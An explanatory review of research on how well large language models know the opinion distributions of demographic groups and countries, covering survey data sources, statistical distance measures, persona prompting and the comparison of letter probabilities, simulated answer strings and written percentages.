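# What Large Language Models Know About Public Opinion, and How Probing Reveals It

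## What does it mean for a language model to know public opinion?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it by people saying what they think. To predict such writing well, the model has to learn something about who tends to think what. To measure how much it has learned, researchers usually give it the multiple-choice questions that pollsters ask people, then compare its answers with people's answers.

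Whether marijuana should be legal is a matter of opinion, but how a given group of people would answer that question is a matter of fact. The correct answer is the group's *opinion distribution*, the share of the group that chooses each option, for example 60% yes and 40% no. Anyone with good survey data can check a model's predictions against it.

*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a 2026 paper by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, predict a group's answers much better than the model's own answers do. Whether this amounts to unexpressed knowledge depends on what "opinion" and "know" mean, and on the measure used.

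### Three things people call a model's opinion

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, asked one of the company's models a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model put 67.3% of its probability on "Depends on the situation" and 0.8% on "Morally unacceptable". This is the model's *stated opinion*, the answer it gives when the prompt names nobody else. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model put 73.9% on "Morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "Morally acceptable". This is a *simulated answer*, and it was inaccurate, because about 31% of Russian survey respondents chose "unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "acceptable".

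Neither result shows whether the model had the information that Russians divide this way. To find out, one would have to ask the model for the percentages or examine its internals. Jahanparast and colleagues look for this *knowledge of the distribution*.

Researchers disagree about whether an opinion stated by a model is really an opinion. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang et al., 2024) uses a social-science definition in which an opinion requires an object, an evaluation and an agent who evaluates, and it treats the model as the agent. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) uses the term "LM opinions" only for brevity, and takes the view that models have no opinions of their own but reflect those of the people who shaped them.

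A model's knowledge of what groups think does not depend on which group is right. Companies also deliberately change the opinions their models express. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT be objective by default. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the company's researchers found that the remaining bias most often appeared as personal opinions, lopsided coverage or emotional escalation. A model that declines to take a side on abortion may still have good information about how Republicans divide over it.

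Simulated answers are harder to distinguish from knowledge of the distribution, but a coin-flip experiment illustrates the difference. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and had it simulate a flip. If the prompt sets heads at 70%, a faithful simulation gives the token "H" a probability of 0.7. The model's token probabilities were far from the correct values, even though the prompt stated them. When the model instead wrote out the percentages or produced a sequence of 30 flips, the results were much closer.

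A *persona prompt* names a group or describes a person before asking a survey question. Researchers can then measure the model's answer in two ways. The *log-probability distribution* is the set of probabilities the model gives the option letters as its next token, rescaled to sum to one. The *verbalized distribution* is the set of percentages the model writes when asked what share of the group would choose each option. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two in three models and found that the most likely answer differed on 37% of questions from the World Values Survey. The paper calls the written percentages the model's "knowledge distribution". That label is too strong, because the percentages are just another output and may not reflect all the information the model holds.

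Different users need different things from this list. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) want to help pollsters pilot a questionnaire or decide which groups to over-sample before they pay for the real survey. A table of percentages is enough for that, and they do not propose to replace the respondents. Researchers who simulate a town's residents also need individual answers that vary as real people's answers do. For developers who want to align models with people who disagree, knowing the distribution is only a start. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that matching a group's racist views would not be a success.

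### Where the real answers come from

Most of the American evidence comes from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults whom the Pew Research Center surveys many times a year in "waves". Pew mails invitations to randomly chosen addresses from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes part.

Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports that 5,166 of the 5,602 panelists sampled for the August 2026 wave answered, a response rate of 92%. But that rate covers only people already on the panel. About 12% had responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited then agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

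Pew repairs what it can with weights. If college graduates made up half of a sample but a third of the population, each graduate would count for about 0.67 of a person and everyone else for about 1.33. Pew does this for many traits at once, including age, education, race, religion, party and how people voted in 2024. A group's opinion distribution on question $q$ is then a weighted sum, which Santurkar and colleagues write as

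$$D_H(q)=\sum_{h\in H} w_h\,F(h,q),\qquad \sum_{h\in H} w_h=1,$$

where $H$ is the set of respondents, $w_h$ is a person's weight, and $F(h,q)$ is that person's answer, coded as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Weights correct only for traits that Pew measures. If the 3% differ from everyone else in some further way, the reference distribution is wrong, and a model that matches it is wrong too.

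Surveys also measure small groups imprecisely. The August 2026 wave has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample, but 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later. Some groups in model studies are far smaller. Suh and colleagues list atheists as 0.6% of one 2021 wave. If that is a share of the 2,596 people who answered, the group has about 16 people, and a 60/40 split among them has a margin of roughly 24 points even before weighting. A model's prediction that differs from the surveyed split by ten points may therefore be closer to the truth than the survey result.

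Researchers compare opinion across countries using the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981. In *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set*, Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues set a target of 1,200 effective respondents per country, with 1,000 in countries of fewer than two million people and at least 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China and Brazil. Interviewers mostly work face to face, and each national team must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by 15% or more of the population. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, but studies of language models have so far relied on the seventh.

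Three datasets turn these surveys into tests for models.

| Dataset | Compiled by | Questions | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Santurkar and colleagues | 1,498, from 15 American Trends Panel waves of 2017 to 2021 | 60 US demographic groups |
| SubPOP | Suh and colleagues | 3,229 from later American Trends Panel waves, plus 133 from the General Social Survey | 22 US demographic groups |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Durmus and colleagues | 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, 353 from the World Values Survey | Countries |

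OpinionQA also has a subset of 500 questions on which groups often disagree. Much later work uses only this subset. This makes sense because when Democrats and Republicans answer a question alike, a model can predict both groups' answers without knowing anything specific to either group.

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP for training as well as testing. They left out every survey wave that OpinionQA draws on, so that OpinionQA would be new to a model trained on SubPOP, and they took the extra 133 questions from a survey run by a different institution. The 22 groups are defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology and religion, and combining them with about 3,000 questions gives some 70,000 group-question pairs. GlobalOpinionQA treats each country as a single group. Its formula counts respondents without weighting them, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that it hides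 the variety of opinion within a country.

### How far is a prediction from the truth?

Suppose a group splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question and a model predicts 90/10. The model predicts the majority answer correctly but gets the proportions badly wrong. Researchers measure this error with several statistical distances.

*KL divergence* compares the two distributions option by option. With $p$ for the real shares and $q$ for the predicted ones,

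$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

In the example this is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)\approx-0.243+0.555$, or about 0.311 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Zero means a perfect match. The second term raises the score because the model gave 10% to an answer that 40% of people chose. KL divergence has no upper limit for this kind of error. A prediction of 99/1 scores about 1.175, and a prediction of 100/0 scores infinity. KL divergence is also asymmetric, so if the real split were 90/10 and the prediction 60/40, the result would be about 0.226 instead.

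*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|.$$

Here the distance is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3)=0.30$, so 30% of the answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. The 99/1 prediction is only a little worse, at 0.39.

Neither measure takes any notice of the order of the options, and on many survey questions order matters. Take a four-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", on which a group splits 40/30/20/10. One model predicts 20/50/20/10 and has moved a fifth of the group one step, from "very likely" to "somewhat likely". Another predicts 20/30/20/30 and has moved the same fifth to the far end of the scale. Total variation distance is 0.20 for both. *Wasserstein distance* counts how far the answers had to travel: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the first model and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the second. On an ordered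 scale with $N$ options one can compute it from running totals,

$$\mathrm{WD}(p,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}|F_p(i)-F_q(i)|,$$

where $F_p(i)$ is the share of people who chose option $i$ or an earlier one. Santurkar and colleagues divide this by its maximum, $N-1$, and subtract the result from one to get an alignment score, which makes 0.93 and 0.80 here. With only two options Wasserstein and total variation distance coincide, so the 60/40 example gives 0.30 on both.

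All three measures give good scores to a model that spreads its predictions evenly across the options. Someone who knows nothing about the group and predicts 50/50 gets a KL divergence of about 0.020 and a total variation distance of 0.10, far better than the model that got the majority right and predicted 90/10. Liu and colleagues observed this effect in OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model whose training data contain virtually no Mongolian text. When they compared its verbalized answers with those of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match. The prompt named no country, so the model's answers were the same in every comparison, and Mongolia's high rank cannot reflect any knowledge of Mongolia. The two matched because Mongolians' answers and the model's were both spread nearly evenly across the options.

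A distance therefore needs reference points. Suh and colleagues supply two for OpinionQA. An even spread over all options has an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178 from the real answers. Random resamples of the survey's respondents average 0.031 from the full set, and a model is unlikely to do better than that because the remaining distance is sampling noise. Predictions whose average distance falls between these two values capture at least something about the answers, though not necessarily anything specific to the group in question.

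### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of 32 *layers* in this model. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running sum for each token is called the *residual stream*.

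Each layer contains *attention heads*, small units that move information from one token to another. The rest of the layer processes each token separately. A persona prompt could not work without attention heads. If a prompt mentions Republicans at the start and asks for an answer at the end, the heads must carry information about Republicans to the last token, because the model computes its reply from the residual stream there.

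After the last layer comes the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the final residual-stream vector $x$ to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v)=\frac{e^{\,u_v\cdot x}}{\sum_{w}e^{\,u_w\cdot x}}.$$

(Most models also rescale $x$ just before this step.) These are the *next-token probabilities*. If "A" gets 0.54, "B" gets 0.06 and all other tokens share the rest, dividing the two letters' probabilities by their sum gives the 90/10 split in the example above. For a yes-or-no question, this step reduces the vector's 4,096 numbers to two relevant probabilities. The vector could easily contain a good estimate of the group's split that these two probabilities do not reflect.

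How to read those letter probabilities also depends on the model's training. A *base model* is trained only to continue text. The survey form doesn't identify who filled it in, so the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" can naturally be read as a guess about a mixed population of writers. *Post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, rewards good replies, which usually give one definite answer, so the probabilities tend to concentrate on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Suh and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B put most of its probability on a single letter, such as "A". When a post-trained model gives 90/10 for a group that splits 60/40, its estimate of the group may be wrong, or the estimate may be fair and post-training may have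 pushed the probabilities toward one answer. The letter probabilities look the same in both cases.

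## How closely do models' answers match the opinions of real groups?

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea of replacing survey respondents with a language model in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short first-person backstories for real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, using each person's race, gender, age, ideology and party. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then continued the text, for instance by naming a presidential candidate as the person's choice. Researchers still call such simulated respondents "silicon samples".

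Within broad groups, the simulated votes agreed well with the real ones. They agreed least for independents, as one would expect if the model relied mostly on party. The backstories stated each person's party and ideology, which nearly determine how most partisans vote, so a model can predict a conservative Republican's vote correctly with very little information about what conservatives think.

Attitudes have since proved harder to simulate than votes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists later studies in which simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups. It also cites a study in which an ordinary statistical model, without a language model, did as well as the best simulated respondents.

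### From votes to opinions

Santurkar and colleagues moved from votes to the Pew questions of OpinionQA. They tested nine models from OpenAI and the developer AI21 Labs and took two measurements, both using the alignment score (one minus the normalized Wasserstein distance). *Representativeness* is a model's average score when the prompt names no group. They computed it for the US public and for each of 60 demographic groups. *Steerability* is the average score when the prompt does name the group, which they measured for 22 groups on 500 divisive questions:

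$$S_m^G=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{c}\;\mathcal{A}\big(D_m(q;c),\,D_G(q)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the alignment score, $D_G(q)$ is the group's real opinion distribution, and $D_m(q;c)$ is the model's distribution under wording $c$. The three wordings identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, the formula keeps only the wording that scored best. This inflates the models' scores, because nobody could pick the best wording without already having the survey results.

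Even so, all 60 groups resembled the US public more closely than any of the models did, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Naming a group in the prompt usually improved the match, but by roughly the same amount for every group, so the groups that a model had matched badly were still matched worse than the others.

After post-training, text-davinci-003 matched both liberals and the very conservative less closely than the base model davinci did. Its scores were 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for the very conservative, compared with 0.774 and 0.772 for davinci. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, as it did on Joe Biden's approval rating. To find out whose views those answers reflected, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's real distribution until the most common answer dominated.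 On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates. It would therefore have seemed an excellent model of Democrats on a test that compared only majority answers.

All nine models are now obsolete, but the finding about steering has held. Liu and colleagues reviewed the work since then and concluded that personas and example answers narrow the gaps between models' answers and real groups' opinions but don't close them.

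Durmus and colleagues compared their model's answers with those of people in different countries. With no country in the prompt, the answers were most similar to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Even then, the differences could be large. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of people in the USA, 48.7% in Turkey and 83.1% in Russia chose it. Naming a country moved the answers toward the opinions of people there, but sometimes well past their actual views, as with Russians' views on sex outside marriage. Translating the questions did not have this effect. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to American opinion than to Russian.

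### What newer models achieve

The result about language was still true of much larger models three years later. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages. When asked in the local language, three of the four models gave answers slightly further from local opinion. Naming the country brought all four models' answers closer to local opinion, and for three of them it helped most when the prompt asked for a prediction about someone from that country.

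| Model | Gap to real answers, no country named | Gap when predicting a person from the country | Improvement | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.270 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.283 | 0.034 | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.293 | 0.019 | 92.7% |

The gap is a Wasserstein distance scaled to run from 0 to 1, or total variation distance where the options have no order. Much of a gap of 0.27 to 0.29 is unavoidable in this design, because each model gave one answer per question and country, and one answer cannot match a divided public. If a country splits 60/40, the majority answer has a gap of 0.40 and the minority answer 0.60. The modest improvements are therefore more informative than the gaps.

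Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, avoided the problem by asking for percentages. They put 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They divided respondents into 20 groups by combining five ideologies, two genders and two racial categories. The survey has about 60,000 respondents, so most of these groups are large and sampling noise matters much less than in the Pew data.

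Gong and colleagues report an average normalized Wasserstein distance of 0.090 between the real and predicted distributions, with a worst case of 0.396. The average is not directly comparable with the 0.178 that an even spread scores on OpinionQA, because the questions differ and the normalization probably does too. The study also reports an average difference of 0.147 between the real and predicted means. On a common scale, the means of two distributions can't differ by more than their Wasserstein distance, so the 0.147 and 0.090 appear to be on different scales. Within the study, asking for percentages beat simulating twenty individual respondents in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question.

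*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B with simpler predictors. It uses ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. When the models wrote out probabilities, they matched the answers of whole populations well. On the US questions, their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers was between 0.011 and 0.023, where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum.

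Language models did not beat simple statistical methods at predicting individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, using respondents who were not in the test. It predicted 58.9% of the US answers correctly. The best language model tied with it, and a simple regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8% right and the best model 27.7%.

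The comparison favors the lookup table, which had real answers to the same question, while the models had only the profile and the question. The models may still know something about the groups, but anyone who already has survey data on a question gains little by simulating respondents to it. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a Mandarin-language survey, on which the best model was right 52.1% of the time.

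### Too much difference between groups, too little within them

Chen and colleagues also measured how far a person's group determines the answer. Their statistic is $\eta^2$ ("eta squared"), the share of all variation in the answers that group membership explains:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups}+\text{variation within groups}}.$$

Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's answers to a US question on whether it is much better for everyone if the man works outside the home and the woman takes care of the home and family. They explain 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. On confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to 67% in the models'. An analyst who relied on the simulated answers would wrongly conclude that Americans are deeply divided over banks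 along political lines.

Other studies describe a seemingly opposite fault, that simulated people are all alike. When Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer twenty times as a member of one group, it often gave the same answer every time. The standard deviation of these answers was on average 0.423 lower than that of real people's answers. When the model wrote out percentages instead, the standard deviation was slightly too high, by 0.042. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, gave GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models 395 different profiles and also found too little variation in answers about abortion and immigration, especially immigration.

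Both faults can come from a single tendency to answer with the majority view of whatever group the prompt names. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size agree with a statement. Group membership then explains 4% of the variation in answers. A model that always gives the group's majority view turns these shares into 100% and 0%, which removes the variety within each group, widens the difference from 20 points to 100, and makes membership explain all of the variation. If the shares are instead 80% and 60%, the same model answers "agree" for everyone, and the real 20-point difference disappears. Such a model exaggerates a difference when the two groups' majorities are on opposite sides and erases it when they are on the same side.

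Reduced variety within groups can also raise $\eta^2$, even when the group averages don't change. Suppose two groups average 2.4 and 2.6 on a four-point scale, with a variance of 1 within each. Group membership explains about 1% of the variation. If the variance within each group shrinks to 0.05 and the averages stay the same, membership explains about 17%. A high $\eta^2$ therefore doesn't prove that a model has exaggerated the difference between the groups' averages.

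Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups in the share of people who answered at the high end of the scale. With single answers from Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the US questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. On one question, about whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differ by less than 5 points across education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74.

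The extreme cases are more convincing than the averages. The model results use about 100 simulated respondents per question, and in a sample that small, chance inflates $\eta^2$. With seven political categories and 100 people, answers unrelated to politics would still give an $\eta^2$ of about 6% on average. The models' median excess on the US questions was between 3 and 10 percentage points, so chance could account for a good part of it. Chance also inflates the gap between the highest and lowest group. But it cannot explain the extreme cases, such as an $\eta^2$ of 60% instead of 10%, or a gap of 74 points instead of 5.

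Why would a model favor the majority answer at all? Li, Li and Qiu offer a short argument. Suppose a share $p_i$ of a group holds view $i$, and the model answers with view $i$ with probability $q_i$. The chance that its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member is

$$U=\sum_i p_i q_i\;\le\;p_{\max},$$

and the model reaches the maximum only by always giving the most common answer. Training that rewards matching answers would thus push a model toward uniformity, even if its information about the group were perfect. The argument does not fit pretraining, which scores the probability a model gives to the actual text and so favors probabilities equal to the true shares. It fits post-training better.

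Accuracy is a misleading test of simulation. By the paper's figures for abortion, a model that reproduced every group's real shares would score 0.44 on accuracy ($U$), while one that always gave the most common answer would score 0.56. GPT-4 scored 0.49, higher than a model that matched the real shares exactly.

Picking the majority answer probably doesn't fully explain why models exaggerate group differences in these results. Sonnet's median excess on the US questions was no smaller when it wrote out probabilities (0.104) than when it gave single answers (0.081). However, *Necessary for What?* (2026) scores whole distributions and finds that models make the differences between groups too small. It warns that drawing one answer per simulated respondent can make a view that is merely common in a group look nearly unanimous. The two studies use different questions, and Chen and colleagues make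 their claim mainly about attitudes tied to identity, so both may be right about their own material. Nobody has yet shown that models exaggerate group differences in general.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which simulated respondents agreed with one another far more than real people did. Their answers still predicted which questions groups would answer differently, and in which direction, for three of the four group divisions tested.

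### Which groups, topics and countries come out badly

Among Americans, the error varies most with ideology. In the study by Gong and colleagues, it was about 0.015 higher for conservative and very conservative groups than for moderates, or roughly a sixth of the average error. The error for liberal groups was close to that for moderates. Neither gender nor race made a significant difference to the overall error, but the study had only two racial categories, white and non-white, so it could not have detected a model that predicts Black Americans' answers well and Asian Americans' answers badly.

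Santurkar and colleagues found that none of the nine models they tested closely matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons or frequent churchgoers. They note that almost none of the workers who rated answers from OpenAI's models were over 65, according to OpenAI's published description of them.

A recent study of loneliness suggests that stereotypes partly explain why models' answers differ from those of real groups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared three models with survey data from France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The data are people's reports about themselves rather than their opinions, but the test is the same. In all four countries, adults under 35 are lonelier than those over 65, by 0.89 to 1.30 points on a scale from 3 to 9. Mistral Small 4 reversed this gap in France, Italy and Poland, and GPT-5.6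 Terra reversed it in Italy and Poland, mostly because they greatly overestimated how lonely older people are.

DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction of the age gap right everywhere. In France, its estimate of the gap was off by only 0.06 points, but its estimates for both age groups were about 0.7 points too low. These errors cancelled out in the gap, so an accurate gap doesn't guarantee that the estimate for either group is accurate.

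Models make further errors when a profile combines several traits. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a Singaporean study in which models predicted young, male, Chinese and Christian personas best and did much worse on Malays aged 35 to 44. Li, Li and Qiu found that answers about narrow groups may not be consistent with answers about broad ones, as they would have to be in a real population, where the subgroups add up to the whole. When the profile gave only sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to choose. When the profile also gave religion, the most common answer across all profiles was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

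Religion is the easiest topic. On questions about religion and science, naming the country brought GPT-5.4 closer to real answers by 0.187, more than twice its average improvement. Wedgwood and colleagues found the least progress on trust in institutions and on democracy, where Qwen3-235B got slightly worse. GPT-5.4 greatly overstated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. The false divide over American banks is another error about institutional trust. Gong and colleagues infer that GPT-4o-mini does better than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from correlations between topics and a numerical encoding of each question's wording.

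Compared with the answers models give when the prompt names no country, naming one improved the match with public opinion most for Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Britain, and Qwen's match worsened for all three Western countries. If a model's answer without a named country is already fairly close to British opinion, there is little left to gain, so Jordan's place at the top does not mean that models know Jordanians better than Britons. The ranking does suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts, such as the importance of God in people's lives, better than small differences between similar countries.

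Specialized regional models did not fix this. When asked to predict opinion in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, Jais-2-8B-Chat, a model built for Arabic, gave answers slightly further from real opinion (−0.022 on average). The four general models all moved closer, by 0.036 to 0.121. Jais is much smaller than those models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of Arabic training data.

The errors are fairly predictable. Gong and colleagues trained a regression to predict how far off GPT-4o-mini's percentages would be, using only the wording of the question, the group and the type of prompt. The regression explained 53% of the variation in the error on questions left out of the training data. For distributions built from repeated single answers, the same approach did worse than using the average error every time.

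## Which way of asking brings out the most knowledge?

GPT-4o-mini predicted groups' answers better when it wrote out percentages than when it answered twenty times as a member of the group. Many other models show the same pattern, and in some tests the choice of method affects accuracy more than the choice of model. Researchers use four main methods to get a predicted opinion distribution from a model. A poor result from one of them may reflect the method rather than the model's lack of information about the group.

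### One question in four forms

In a Pew survey, 54.8% of respondents said that believing in God is important for being considered a good and moral person (option A), and 45.2% said it is not (option B). Researchers most often get a model's prediction of this split from the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. The prompt asks the model to simulate an answer from a group, shows a few unrelated questions to make the format clear, and ends with the question, its options and the word "Answer:". The probabilities of "A" and "B", rescaled to sum to 100%, are called the log-probability distribution, which might be 90/10, for example.

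This works only if the model's next token is an answer letter, but a model may begin with a phrase such as "My answer is". *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tests versions that insert this phrase before reading the probabilities, or that rule out every token except the options. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a version that scores the likelihood of each answer, such as "very important", rescales the scores to sum to 100% and averages them over several wordings of the question.

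A researcher can also let the model answer many times and count the answers, instead of reading the probabilities. With one fixed prompt and ordinary sampling, this is a noisier way to measure the letter probabilities. A model that gives "A" a 90% probability would answer "A" about 90 times in 100. The method adds something only if the prompt describes a different person in each run, because the descriptions can then produce variety that a single prompt does not.

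A model can also write 30 simulated answers in one reply, as a string of letters such as "ABBAB...". Seventeen As and thirteen Bs would give an estimate of 57/43. Even if the model drew each letter at random from the true shares, its estimate would miss the real split by about 7 points on average. But the letters are not independent, because the model can take account of those it has already written. When Meister and colleagues had GPT-4 write out 30 flips of a biased coin, the probability of heads changed from one position in the string to the next.

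Finally, the model can write the percentages themselves, for example 55% for A and 45% for B, so it doesn't have to pick one answer or simulate random choice.

### Models describe a group better than they imitate it

Meister and colleagues compared letter probabilities, strings and percentages in five models. They used 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read acclaimed books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better. Anthropic's service did not provide token probabilities.

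| Model | Percentages | String of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even spread over the options scored 0.363. All the percentages and strings scored better than that, and all the letter probabilities scored worse. GPT-4 had the worst letter probabilities and nearly the best percentages, so anyone who tested only its letter probabilities would have badly underestimated what it knows.

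Meister and colleagues call the difference between strings and percentages the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*, and measure it as the relative increase in error:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\text{string})}{\mathrm{TV}(\text{percentages})}-1.$$

The gap between answering with a string and answering with percentages ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. Some of this gap comes from the format. On average, 30 random draws from the real distribution are 0.115 away from it, so a model that knew the exact shares and sampled from them perfectly would still do worse with a string than with percentages.

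The letter probabilities are mostly too extreme, and *temperature scaling* can correct this. It raises each probability to a power and rescales the results:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=2$, a 90/10 split becomes 75/25, and the ranking of the options stays the same. Meister and colleagues chose the $\tau$ that brought the probabilities closest to the survey results, and GPT-4's error fell from 0.550 to 0.273, slightly below the error of its strings. Its letter probabilities therefore contained much correct information but were too extreme. However, choosing $\tau$ requires real survey answers, so this is calibration rather than a way of asking.

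For Llama-3-70B, the error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. It should have fallen further, because a large enough $\tau$ turns any set of nonzero probabilities into an almost even spread, which would give an error of 0.363. Either the search for $\tau$ stopped too early or some options had a recorded probability of zero. The result is therefore weak evidence that Llama's letter probabilities lack information.

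The averages also hide a large difference between topics. When the prompt named a group, GPT-4's percentages had an error of 0.181 on OpinionQA, less than half the 0.381 of an even spread, but on the book survey every model's percentages had a larger error than the even spread's 0.223. Naming the group raised Opus's error on that survey from 0.210 to 0.285. One reason is stereotyping. On average, the models put 25% of Democrats in the "very likely to read" category, when the real share was 12%.

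The book results are not as bad as they look, because only about 18 people from each group rated each book. If all four answers were equally popular, chance would still make a perfect prediction differ from the answers of 18 people by about 0.16.

Adding real survey data to the prompt can greatly reduce a model's error. When Meister and colleagues included the group's actual distributions on five related questions, Opus's error on OpinionQA fell from 0.238 to 0.146, the lowest in the study. GPT-4's error hardly changed, from 0.181 to 0.179. These examples give the model information about the group, so the improvement does not show how much knowledge the model already had.

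Crowd workers who guessed the percentages scored 0.250 on OpinionQA and the book survey combined, and GPT-4 scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues do not find GPT-4's better score encouraging, because people are poor judges of what the other party thinks.

Written answers do not always beat probabilities. Meister and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hu and Levy in which direct probabilities generally matched or beat prompted answers on tasks such as word prediction and sentence completion. They point out that their own models had gone through post-training, which can distort token probabilities, and that survey questions involve real uncertainty.

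### Larger tests and newer models

Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers with ten open models and eight methods. They gave the models descriptions of individual respondents to four political surveys and averaged the predictions within each subgroup. Compared with letter probabilities, percentages reduced the total variation distance by about 0.22 and 0.30 on two German elections with nine and ten options. On the 2016 US presidential vote, with three options, the reduction was only 0.03 and not statistically significant. The advantage of percentages may therefore grow with the number of options, although the two countries' surveys also differed in language and respondent profiles.

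The percentages were also more stable. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and replaced the letters with full text, then measured how often the model's top answer stayed the same. The largest models scored 0.27 with letter probabilities and 0.60 with percentages, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The letter probabilities therefore depended heavily on how the question was laid out.

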